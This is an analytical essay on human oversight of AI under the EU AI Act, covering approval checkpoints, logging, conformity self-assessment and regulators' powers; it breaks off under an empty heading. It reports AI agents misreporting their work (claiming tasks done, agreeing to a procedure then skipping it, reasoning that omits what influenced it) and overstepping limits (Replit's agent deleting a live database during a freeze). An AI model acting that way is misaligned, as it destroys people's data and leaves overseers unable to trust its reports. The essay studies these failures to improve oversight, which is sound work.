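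The objection to kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A recruiter with a stop button can react to a fault nobody predicted, which is one of the better reasons for having a person there. She must notice the fault first, so the main weakness is in monitoring. However, paragraph 4 doesn't explicitly require real-time monitoring, and it lists reversing an output as an alternative to disregarding or overriding it.

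The provider's design also affects how much control is feasible. The agent's messages could wait in an outbox for two hours, just as the ranking software's rejection emails could wait for a day. If no design allows effective oversight, the natural conclusion is that the agent isn't fit for high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues reach that conclusion for high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Baum and colleagues would also defer deployment where the conditions for oversight can't be met, though they leave open whether deploying anyway would breach Article 14.

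The argument is stronger for agents with open-ended access to other software and for groups of agents that interact at high speed. It is also strong on information, since Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act requires model developers to disclose too little to support close oversight of agents built on another firm's model.

Their claim that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies is less convincing. Article 26(1) requires the employer to follow the instructions for use, which must describe those measures. Article 26(3) preserves the employer's freedom to organise its resources to implement them, which would make little sense if implementing them were optional.

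### Approval before an action

The most direct remedy is to require human approval before the agent takes a high-risk action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which the software pauses before such an action, shows a responsible person the relevant steps that led to it, waits for a decision, and records it. The person needs to see those steps because an invitation can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know how the agent chose the candidate.

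Reviewing every step takes time and attention. If the agent gets 999 steps in 1,000 right and asks about all 3,000, about three of the requests the recruiter sees will be bad. After a few hundred, she will probably approve them without reading, for the same reason that drivers stop watching a car that steers itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* concedes that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose". It probably wouldn't satisfy the letter either, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

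So the agent should ask less often, but how often? Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a formula for the spacing of checks. Let *p* be the probability that a step is correct, given that all the earlier ones were, and *τ* the lowest acceptable probability that a whole stretch between two checks is free of errors. The longest acceptable stretch is

*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

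Their illustration uses *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, which gives 13 steps. An employer would presumably want better than even odds. With a target of 90%, an agent that is right 99% of the time needs a check every 10 steps, or 300 checks over a 3,000-step task. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time needs one every 105 steps, or 29 checks. Without checks or corrections, even the more accurate agent would have only about a 5% chance of completing the task without an error.

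The formula is only as accurate as the figure for *p*, which someone has to measure on the actual task. It also gives all errors the same weight, whether a misplaced comma or a message sent to the wrong person. Li and colleagues therefore also want a check before every irreversible action, wherever it falls in the sequence.

But better spacing won't prevent omission errors, because the agent asks only about actions it is about to take, not about the 340 people it found and left out. The recruiter has to look at a sample of those people herself.

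### A record of every action

A second proposal is to keep evidence of each action and involve a person only in the doubtful ones. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that an agent's actions can be harmless individually but harmful together. For example, an agent may have permission to read, export and delete data, but doing all three in that order can amount to stealing the data and removing the original. The post proposes software that permits each consequential action, refuses it or refers it to a person, and records the reason.

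It also calls for risk estimates with a margin of uncertainty. An overseer might let an action through if its estimated risk is 0.4 and probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45, but want to see it first if the risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. The records would form a chain in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. This would reveal later tampering, but not whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded.

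Nannini and colleagues would also record the overseer's part, including what the software showed her, what she decided and why. They argue that without such records a provider can show that it designed oversight but not that anyone exercised it.

Article 14 doesn't mention a duty to keep evidence for each action, so the post goes too far in reading one into it. The logging duty in Article 12 concerns events relevant to particular purposes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post in the comments, develops a tool that produces such records, so he has an interest in the stricter reading. There is still a good practical case for keeping them, because nobody can reconstruct 3,000 steps from memory.

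The log requires storage and someone's time to read it, and the employer has to protect and eventually delete the large collection of candidates' personal data it contains. The post itself says that a log nobody reads isn't effective oversight. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, raises a more basic objection by asking why anyone gave one agent permission to read, export and delete the same data. A log would show the theft in detail, but withholding one of those permissions might have prevented it.

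### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues describe what they call anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms before the agent begins, afterwards inspects what it did, and revises the terms for the next run. The terms cover the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should take into account, and when it must hand over to a person. For the recruiting agent, the terms might allow up to 60 messages, prohibit rejecting candidates, and require the agent to give candidates on any shift a fair chance to reply and to refer anyone who mentions a disability to the recruiter.

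The employer can also test the terms on simulated candidates, or have the agent submit its plan before it contacts anybody. Checking in advance is the only approach that deals well with the night-shift nurses. Their disadvantage is almost impossible to notice across 3,000 steps, but a plan would show its cause in a single line saying that the first ten to accept get the interviews. The recruiter can change that line to give everyone two days to answer.

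An agent can break a written limit. Li and colleagues mention that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database without authorisation during a freeze on changes. If an action would be disastrous, the software around the agent should make it impossible. The Spanish data protection authority's guidance offers a useful rule of thumb that, without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and independent action that affects people. The recruiting agent combines all three, and its input is untrusted because strangers write the profiles it reads. The employer could split the agent so that the part that reads profiles cannot send messages.

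Values are harder to enforce than prohibitions because the agent must first recognise that a value is at stake. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on ready-made ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from noisy ones. Their method also takes continual work, and they admit that an employer could follow it in form only, with well-written limits and scheduled inspections that change nothing. They developed the account for one person supervising her own agents, and say it needs further work where an institution is in charge, as it is for most deployers of high-risk systems.

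Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, so limits written once at installation would hardly be enough. Baum and colleagues argue that their approach fits this requirement because setting terms, running the system and inspecting the runs form a cycle that continues throughout use, and because the terms specify when a person must step in. That seems right as long as someone does inspect the runs and can stop one in progress. They leave open whether an employer that writes its own terms substantially modifies the system and so becomes its provider. It probably doesn't if the provider planned for such settings in its assessment, since the Act's definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee in that assessment.

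None of the three approaches is enough alone, but an employer can choose whichever suits each action the agent takes.

| Action | Can the employer undo it? | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|
| Search and score profiles | Yes, by repeating the search | Limits on sources; a person reviews a sample of those left out |
| Send first messages | No, once candidates have read them | A recruiter approves the list and the wording together; the messages wait in an outbox |
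| Answer questions about pay or contracts | Hardly, because candidates may rely on the answer | The agent uses approved answers and refers everything else |
| Book interviews | Yes, but at a cost to the candidate | Automatic, under a rule that the recruiter approved in the plan |
| Delete candidates' files | Perhaps not | The agent has no permission |

A case involving Air Canada shows why the third row is strict. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. Li and colleagues recount that the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and that the tribunal rejected this argument.

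### The agent's own account

The recruiter will probably begin with the agent's summary, because it is shorter than the log. There the recruiter might read that the agent contacted all 60 candidates and gave each of them two days to reply. Baum and colleagues cite a study of agents in live use that catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In one of them, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. The study shows that this happens, but not how often it would happen in recruitment.

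Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can omit things that influenced them. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of a complete one.

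Both models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. Written reasoning may also be more informative on tasks that a model can't solve without writing out the steps. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make the results less representative of ordinary use. If the agent's reasoning doesn't mention a candidate's career break, the recruiter still can't rule out that the break counted against her.

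Li and colleagues explain why reading the agent's record more closely can't always settle such doubts. A reference in a scientific paper looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, and only a search of the literature can show whether it does. They report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. Similarly, an agent's note that it found no nursing registration for a candidate reads the same whether the register has no entry or the agent never opened it. A second AI system that checks the same notes has the same problem, because it has no further information. It may guess correctly most of the time, but it can't be certain in every case.

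The recruiter should therefore use the summary to decide what to check, and check it against records the agent didn't write. The mail server shows how many candidates received a message, and the nursing register shows who is registered. No such record exists for the agent's reasons, but she can have the agent score the same profile again without the career break, several times if scores vary between runs, and see whether the result changes.

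## Self-assessment under the Act, and who can inspect the evidence

When a software company declares that recruiters can effectively oversee its AI agent, the Act usually relies on the company's own assessment and doesn't require an outside check before the product goes on sale. Authorities have the power to examine the evidence later.

### Internal control

Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider does this alone. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the required procedure for points 2 to 8 of the annex, which cover everything except biometrics, is called internal control. The company that makes the ranking software may hire an auditor but doesn't have to.

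Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the software in an EU database. It has to keep the declaration for ten years and show it to authorities on request.

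Suppose the company states in its documentation that a recruiter can override any score with one click and that a training video explains automation bias. It can confirm both statements without watching anyone use the software. Article 9 requires the company to test the system, but the company designs the tests and decides whether the system passed. Annex VI doesn't expressly require the company to find out whether recruiters catch wrong scores.

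The company also makes the first judgement about whether a later version is a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

### When an outside body must take part

Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated. The maker of the football club's face recognition software can choose internal control, which means assessing the system itself, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Since the standards are unfinished, most makers of biometric systems would need a notified body if the rules applied today, but they could assess their own systems once a complete set of standards exists.

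For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority, the national authority that checks products on the market, takes the notified body's place.

Products under Annex I, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, and the AI requirements become part of it. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that adding AI to a product doesn't oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body if the product law lets it rely on standards instead. But the manufacturer then also needs standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements, including human oversight.

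A notified body can inspect much more than a customer can. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the technical documentation and has full access to the training and test data where this is relevant and necessary. It can demand more evidence, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If everything else has proved insufficient, it can ask for access to the trained model. After approval, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

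A notified body with these powers can still miss a fault. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality management system. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the medical device rules of the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits or examine devices, unless there were signs of a problem.

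### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

The self-assessment with the largest effect comes earlier, when a provider decides whether its Annex III system falls under the exception in Article 6(3), which would exempt it from Article 14. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval for this decision, but the European Commission's *Article 6* text requires it to document the decision before selling the system, register the system, and give the documentation to a national authority on request.

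The ranking software can't use the exception because it profiles people. But suppose another company sells a program that scores each CV for completeness. The company could argue that the program evaluates a document, not a person, and that this is a narrow procedural task. If recruiters then skip the CVs with low scores, applicants with unusual careers may lose out much as they would under a ranking system. The employer would not receive instructions for use under Article 13 or be required to appoint an overseer.

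The Omnibus made such decisions harder for outsiders to question. It deleted two items from the information these providers must register, including a short summary of why they consider the system not to be high-risk. The entry still includes the condition the provider relies on, such as a narrow procedural task. An authority can request the full reasoning, but a journalist or a rejected applicant can't. Article 80, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, provides a separate procedure for authorities that suspect a wrong classification. They can evaluate the system, require the provider to comply, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

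### The deployer's own arrangements

The employer assesses itself even more informally. It decides who is competent to oversee the ranking software, how much training they need and how many applications one recruiter can handle. It doesn't have to declare that these arrangements meet Article 26(2) or send them to anyone before it starts using the software.

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment includes how they will implement human oversight. They must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but they don't have to wait for approval. Ordinary private employers don't have to do this assessment.

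### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider that follows a harmonised standard can more easily defend its self-assessment, because it can show that it did what the standard prescribes and rely on the presumption of conformity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) treats this presumption as the main role of standards in the assessment. Following a standard is voluntary, but without one the software company has to argue that its override button, warnings and instructions together make oversight effective.

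The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard on oversight covered stop buttons but not workload, meeting it would not show that a screen that gives recruiters nine seconds per applicant complies. No presumption is available for Article 14 yet, because the standard on oversight is still a draft.

An authority can rebut the presumption. It might find that the company didn't follow the standard, for instance because the override button fails on long lists. Or it might find that the company followed every clause but still built a system that people can't oversee. If the authority ran a trial and recruiters with the prescribed button and warning approved nearly every wrong score, that would be good evidence that the software breaches Article 14, even if it follows the standard. Article 79 requires an authority that takes measures against a system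 to state whether the cause is a shortcoming in a standard, so the legislators expected that standards might fall short.

Once the company shows that it followed the standard, the presumption still leaves the authority to produce evidence that the result is inadequate. An authority with few staff will seldom run a trial to get that evidence. Article 82 also lets an authority require action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

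### What the authorities can inspect

Market surveillance authorities have the widest powers. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, as amended by the Omnibus, providers must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess the system's conformity, and only after tests and checks based on the documents and data have proved insufficient.

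An authority would usually learn more about oversight from the employer's logs and from watching recruiters work than from source code. Article 74 also applies the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems and extends it to all operators, including deployers. This regulation lets authorities demand documents, inspect premises without notice, and obtain products under a false identity to test them. An authority could pose as an employer, buy access to the ranking software and submit invented CVs that are identical except for a career break. It could also visit a real employer and ask how many scores the recruiters changed.

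The Omnibus gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole responsibility for some systems, including most whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them. If a large model developer sold its own recruiting agent, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while a national authority would normally supervise the employer. Neither would automatically have all the evidence, because the developer has the test results and the employer has the recruiters' decisions. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

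The AI Office can question staff, order a company to explain its system, and appoint outside experts. It can also order a company to keep data. Companies generally have to keep logs for only six months, but the AI Office can penalise a breach for five years after it ended. If the AI Office doesn't order a company to keep its logs in time, the company may lawfully have deleted the best evidence.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

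An equality body or a data protection authority may suspect discrimination before a market surveillance authority does. Article 77 gives such public bodies access to the information and documentation they need for their work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows both the old and the new wording. Under the old wording, such a body could request documentation on an Annex III system and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now has to ask that authority, which obtains the material from the provider or deployer if necessary.

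The new version is broader in some ways, as it covers information as well as documentation, no longer mentions only Annex III, and requires the authorities to help each other. But it makes the equality body depend on another office, which must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. The amendment does not affect any powers the body has under other laws to question companies directly.

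If the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Testing could be effective for investigating the career-break problem, because the two bodies could vary one fact at a time and wouldn't have to rely on the software company's own tests.

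### What an applicant can find out

The applicant ranked 212th has a narrower right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people can obtain an explanation from the deployer when it bases a decision on the output of any Annex III system other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

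In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a GDPR judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice said more about what a useful explanation contains. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such automated decisions. The Court held that the company that ran the check must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

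Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this objection has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A national law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Under the Court's approach, the employer might tell the applicant that she would have ranked 40th without the three-year gap in her CV. This would help her decide whether to complain. But the GDPR right applies only to decisions that count as automated, so it may not cover her if a recruiter read her CV before rejecting her. Article 86 has no such limit, which is its main advantage. According to an opinion article on the AlgoSoc site, Article 86 is likely to have little practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That seems too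 pessimistic for hiring, where a person often takes part in the decision.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 alone may not achieve this. It doesn't entitle the applicant to the logs, the test reports or other applicants' scores, so she mostly has to rely on the employer's account of what happened. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can demand those records, but Article 85 doesn't entitle her to see them.

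She can't use Article 86 in practice yet either. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, which includes Article 86. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to Annex III until 2 December 2027. If the employer uses a model already on the market by then, the transitional rule for older systems seems to exempt it from Article 86 as well.

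### Monitoring, incident reports and fines

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor how its system performs after the sale. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template so that providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation. This flexibility may suit a small software company, but it will make it harder for an authority to compare two companies' plans. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data for this monitoring (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter IX*), so the providers of their systems may know less about how those systems perform.

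Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

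A ranking system that illegally discriminates can therefore cause a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. But such an incident is much less obvious than a fatal crash, and the company has to judge whether a difference between groups breaks the law and whether its software caused that difference. If the company concludes that the employer's vacancies explain the difference, the authority may never receive a report.

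Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines. Most breaches by providers and deployers, including those of Articles 14 and 26, can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Giving authorities misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The limit is the higher amount for large companies and the lower amount for small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, small mid-caps.

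A small software company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000 for failing to enable effective oversight and up to €200,000 for misleading the authority about that failure. A company that knows it has breached Article 14 might therefore be tempted to risk the smaller fine to avoid the larger one, though an authority that discovers the deception could impose both.

The table shows which safeguards can work before the ranking software harms an applicant.

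| Safeguard | Who examines the evidence | When | Does it cover the ranking software at a private employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control | The provider | Before sale | Yes |
| Notified body | An outside organisation | Before sale, with later audits | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The deployer | Before first use | No |
| Post-market monitoring | The provider | During use; may catch a fault before it causes harm | Yes |
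| Inspection or test | An authority, sometimes at the request of an equality body | Usually after sale; may come before or after harm | Yes |
| Incident report | The provider, then an authority | After harm | Yes |
| Explanation | The affected person | After the decision | Yes, if the Article 86 conditions are met |
| Fine | An authority or court | After a breach, though the threat may deter one | Yes |

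### The case for self-assessment

Outside assessment takes time and money. The Commission estimated in the memorandum to its 2021 proposal that complying with the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Either sum is trivial for a large company, but a small one that sells several products might notice it. A serious trial of human oversight would probably cost more than these forecasts.

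Delay may matter more than the fee. A notified body that has certified a system must also assess later changes that could affect compliance. If the ranking software needed such a certificate, a company that discovered the career-break fault might have to wait for approval before selling the corrected version. Software changes much more often than a lift or a pacemaker, and a queue at the notified body would delay repairs as well as new features.

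The provider also knows its system best. According to the recitals, professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety, and Annex III systems pose different risks. An assessor who can judge whether a machine will crush a hand may know little about whether a recruiter can recognise an unfair score. Such an assessor might only check that the right documents exist, which the provider can do itself for less.

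Self-assessment is also normal in EU product law, where manufacturers of many everyday products put on the CE marking themselves, but this precedent only partly supports the Act's approach. A toy manufacturer, for instance, may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, and otherwise needs an outside body. The Act treats biometric systems in a similar way. For hiring, credit and education, however, it allows internal control even when no standard exists, so the company both interprets the word "effective" and decides whether it has met that interpretation.

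### The case against it

The software company has a conflict of interest, because it earns money only if it concludes that its product complies. Without lying, it can choose experienced recruiters for its trial, plant errors that are easy to spot, or skip the trial and rely on a description of the override button. A competitor that tests its software properly may find faults that delay its launch, and customers will see the same CE marking on both products.

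The Act also doesn't require anyone independent to examine the evidence before people start to depend on the system, as American hospitals came to depend on the sepsis program. The ranking software could reject thousands of applicants before an authority investigates, and a fine wouldn't get them the interviews they missed.

Later checks depend on authorities having the staff and skills to carry them out, and in 2026 many don't seem ready. The Act's governance chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. Nearly a year later, the European Union still gave late national authorities as a reason for the postponement, and the recitals to the Omnibus also mention delays in setting up the national framework for conformity assessment. They don't give the number of countries or staff involved, so it's hard to say how serious the shortage is. The postponement gives governments until December 2027 to recruit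 staff before the rules apply to hiring software, but it doesn't require them to recruit any particular number.

The same shortage weakens the case for using notified bodies everywhere. The Omnibus lets bodies already approved under other product laws assess AI systems in products covered by those laws for a transitional period, and requires them to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. If every provider of hiring, credit and education software also needed a certificate, many would probably have to wait for assessors who were still learning the work.

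Self-assessment is therefore easier to defend as a temporary arrangement than as a permanent one. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. To judge how well internal control works, the Commission would need authorities to test the systems behind a random sample of declarations. If authorities inspect only the systems that people complain about, they will miss those whose faults no applicant can see.

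## The argument that oversight needs verifiable information

A self-assessment is a party's statement about its own performance that nobody independent has checked. Examples are the software company's declaration that recruiters can effectively oversee its ranking system, a recruiter's statement that she understands the scores, and an AI agent's summary of its own work. Several writers doubt that oversight can be effective if it rests on such statements, and want information that someone other than its source can verify. The Act contains no such requirement, and their argument is about what effective oversight takes in practice, not what the law demands.

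### Three kinds of self-assessment

Operators, such as providers and deployers, assess their own compliance. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they heard that a human was in the loop. Companies therefore have a reason to create the appearance of oversight, whether or not the oversight works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar problem among developers of the most advanced models. Because no mechanism can reliably confirm these developers' claims about safety and security, outsiders must trust them or rely on weak signals, such as how trustworthy the senior managers seem. An employer choosing ranking software has much the same problem, although the paper isn't about Article 14.

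Overseers judge for themselves how well they understand a system, and people tend to overrate their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker or absent for facts and procedures. A recruiter who says she knows how to change a score is therefore probably right, but she is less reliable when she says she knows how the software arrived at it.

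Explanations of AI outputs can produce the same illusion. In a 2021 study by Michael Chromik and colleagues, people without technical training saw how much each factor had contributed to individual predictions and felt they understood the model. Their confidence fell once the researchers tested their understanding. An employer will therefore learn little by asking recruiters at the end of a training course whether they understand the system.

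AI systems also make statements about their own conduct. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared such statements with logs of what the systems did. Shin told six language models to check 50 files, opening each one individually. None of the models did so in any of the 60 sessions run without further pressure or emphasis. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions, then processed the files in a batch every time.

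Nine volunteers then read only the text from 29 sessions and judged whether the model had followed the procedure. The model had followed it in 15 sessions, and the majority verdict was wrong on all 15. Language models acting as judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. A program that read the logs was right at least 95% of the time.

The volunteers were not experts. The models are now old, and a single correcting message fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, so the experiment doesn't show how often current agents misreport their work. Shin also offers a proof that no reader, human or machine, can reliably detect the problem from text alone. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that analysing a message cannot extract information the message doesn't contain. That is true, but a text can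 contain clues, and some were probably there because the judges did somewhat better than guessing.

### The argument in four premises

No single author seems to make the whole argument. Shin comes closest, comparing AI systems with pilots, surgeons and accountants, whose professions came to rely on records of what people did as well as on their word. But that paper is mainly about AI models, not whether overseers understand them. Laux covers overseers and institutions but not AI systems' accounts of themselves. Sterz and colleagues explain why an overseer needs knowledge, and Li and colleagues explain why a system's own record may not provide it. The version below is a reconstruction from these sources.

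1. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems.
2. Effective oversight requires epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see a risk and which action would reduce it.
3. A statement that its source would make whether or not oversight works gives almost no epistemic access.
4. The self-assessments of operators, overseers and AI systems are often statements of this kind.

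Overseers, and the people who check them, therefore need information they can test independently.

### A report compared with a test

The third premise follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let *F* mean that oversight is failing, *W* that it is working, and *E* the evidence. Then

*P*(*F* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *F*)*P*(*F*) / [*P*(*E* | *F*)*P*(*F*) + *P*(*E* | *W*)*P*(*W*)].

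Suppose 1,000 employers use ranking software and oversight is failing at 200 of them. An authority asks every employer whether its oversight works. Among employers with working oversight, 99% say it works, but so do 95% of those with failing oversight. The authority then tests the oversight at each employer, and 95% of the working arrangements pass, as do 10% of the failing ones.

| Evidence | Failing employers | Working employers | Chance that oversight is failing |
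|---|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 190 | 792 | 19.3% |
| Does not report success | 10 | 8 | 55.6% |
| Passes the test | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Does not pass the test | 180 | 40 | 81.8% |

The report of success barely changes the original 20% chance of failure, while passing the test lowers it to under 3%. The figures are invented, but the difference depends on how much likelier the evidence is in one case than in the other, not on the exact numbers. A report that 99% of good employers make is nearly useless if 95% of bad employers make it too. Even ten independent reports of this kind would lower the chance of failure only to about 14%.

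The second row shows that a negative self-assessment is more informative than a positive one. An employer that admits its oversight may not work gives the authority a good reason to look more closely. Similarly, a recruiter who says she doesn't understand the scores deserves more attention than one who says she does.

Economists have a related idea, cheap talk, for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, such statements carry no information if the interests of speaker and listener differ too much. Shin applies the model to AI systems but prefers a different one, in which the speaker chooses what to reveal in order to persuade. That model also seems to describe a company's compliance file better, since every statement in the file may be true and the selection still misleading.

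### How much of this the law requires

The first premise is sound, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which, as Baum and Laux point out, takes more than a human's presence. One objection is that Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A small company could argue that a controlled trial of its ranking software would be disproportionate, and that careful design and good instructions are enough. This objection shows that not every system needs the same amount of checking, but it doesn't show that a company may offer only its own assurances, because less demanding checks exist. For instance, the company could let the recruiter compare the text the software extracted with the original CV. The qualifier is also absent from paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight.

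A bigger difficulty for the argument is that Laux, who thinks oversight should undergo empirical testing, concluded in 2023 that reading such a requirement into the Commission's proposal would go too far. The legislators had not yet agreed on the final text, but when they did, they didn't add an express duty to test whether overseers catch errors, and they dropped Parliament's wording on investigations after an incident.

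The argument therefore doesn't show that a company with only its own assurances has necessarily breached Article 14, because its oversight may in fact work. But the company has little evidence to offer an authority that doubts that the oversight works. The argument is also stronger for the overseer than for the people who check her, because Article 14 directly addresses what she must be able to do, while their access to evidence comes mainly from other articles.

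### Knowing something on someone else's word

The second premise seems too demanding if it requires overseers to test everything themselves. Most people know their date of birth only because somebody told them. A recruiter can likewise learn from the instructions that the software handles foreign degrees badly, without testing it.

The premise should therefore require a source that would probably have told the recruiter something else if the facts had been different. The possibility of a check can make a source more reliable in this way even if nobody carries one out. A software company that expects customers to test its accuracy figure has a reason to get it right, so the recruiter can trust the figure more without testing it herself. But somebody must be able to test it, and must do so often enough that the company takes the possibility seriously.

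Li and colleagues use the term "reference information" for the trusted information that someone compares a system's behaviour against, such as reliable labels or a specification that the responsible person has authorised. They show that it sometimes has to come from outside the system's own record. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one.

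One of the paper's examples is a report by the consultancy Deloitte that the Australian government published. It contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and the error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. The reference information was the judgment itself. In the ranking example, it can be the applicant's original CV. If the software has turned six years of experience into six months, its own record will look consistent but will not match the CV.

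Other questions need no outside information, because the record contains the answer. For example, anyone can see from the list whether the software sorted the applicants by score.

An independent record may still lack the relevant fact, such as whether a human could have intervened. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) notes that an ordinary log shows what the system did and when, but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop it. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't add this information. Janssen argues that the record has to classify events in legally relevant terms and show how they are connected, for example by linking a rejection email to the period in which a named recruiter could have withdrawn it. The paper proposes to test this by giving three panels of experts different kinds of record, but reports no results.

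In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks what a hospital could show six months after a doctor overrode an AI recommendation. The hospital can probably show that the override happened, but it may be unable to show what was on the doctor's screen, which version of the model was running, or whether she could still have changed the outcome. Royce Priem, another participant, replies that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so nobody can reconstruct them unless the software recorded them then. These are the participants' views, not the Commission's, and Phiri promotes a framework for such records. But they are right that whoever designs the system has to decide well in advance what people will be able to verify.

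### How often self-assessments are empty

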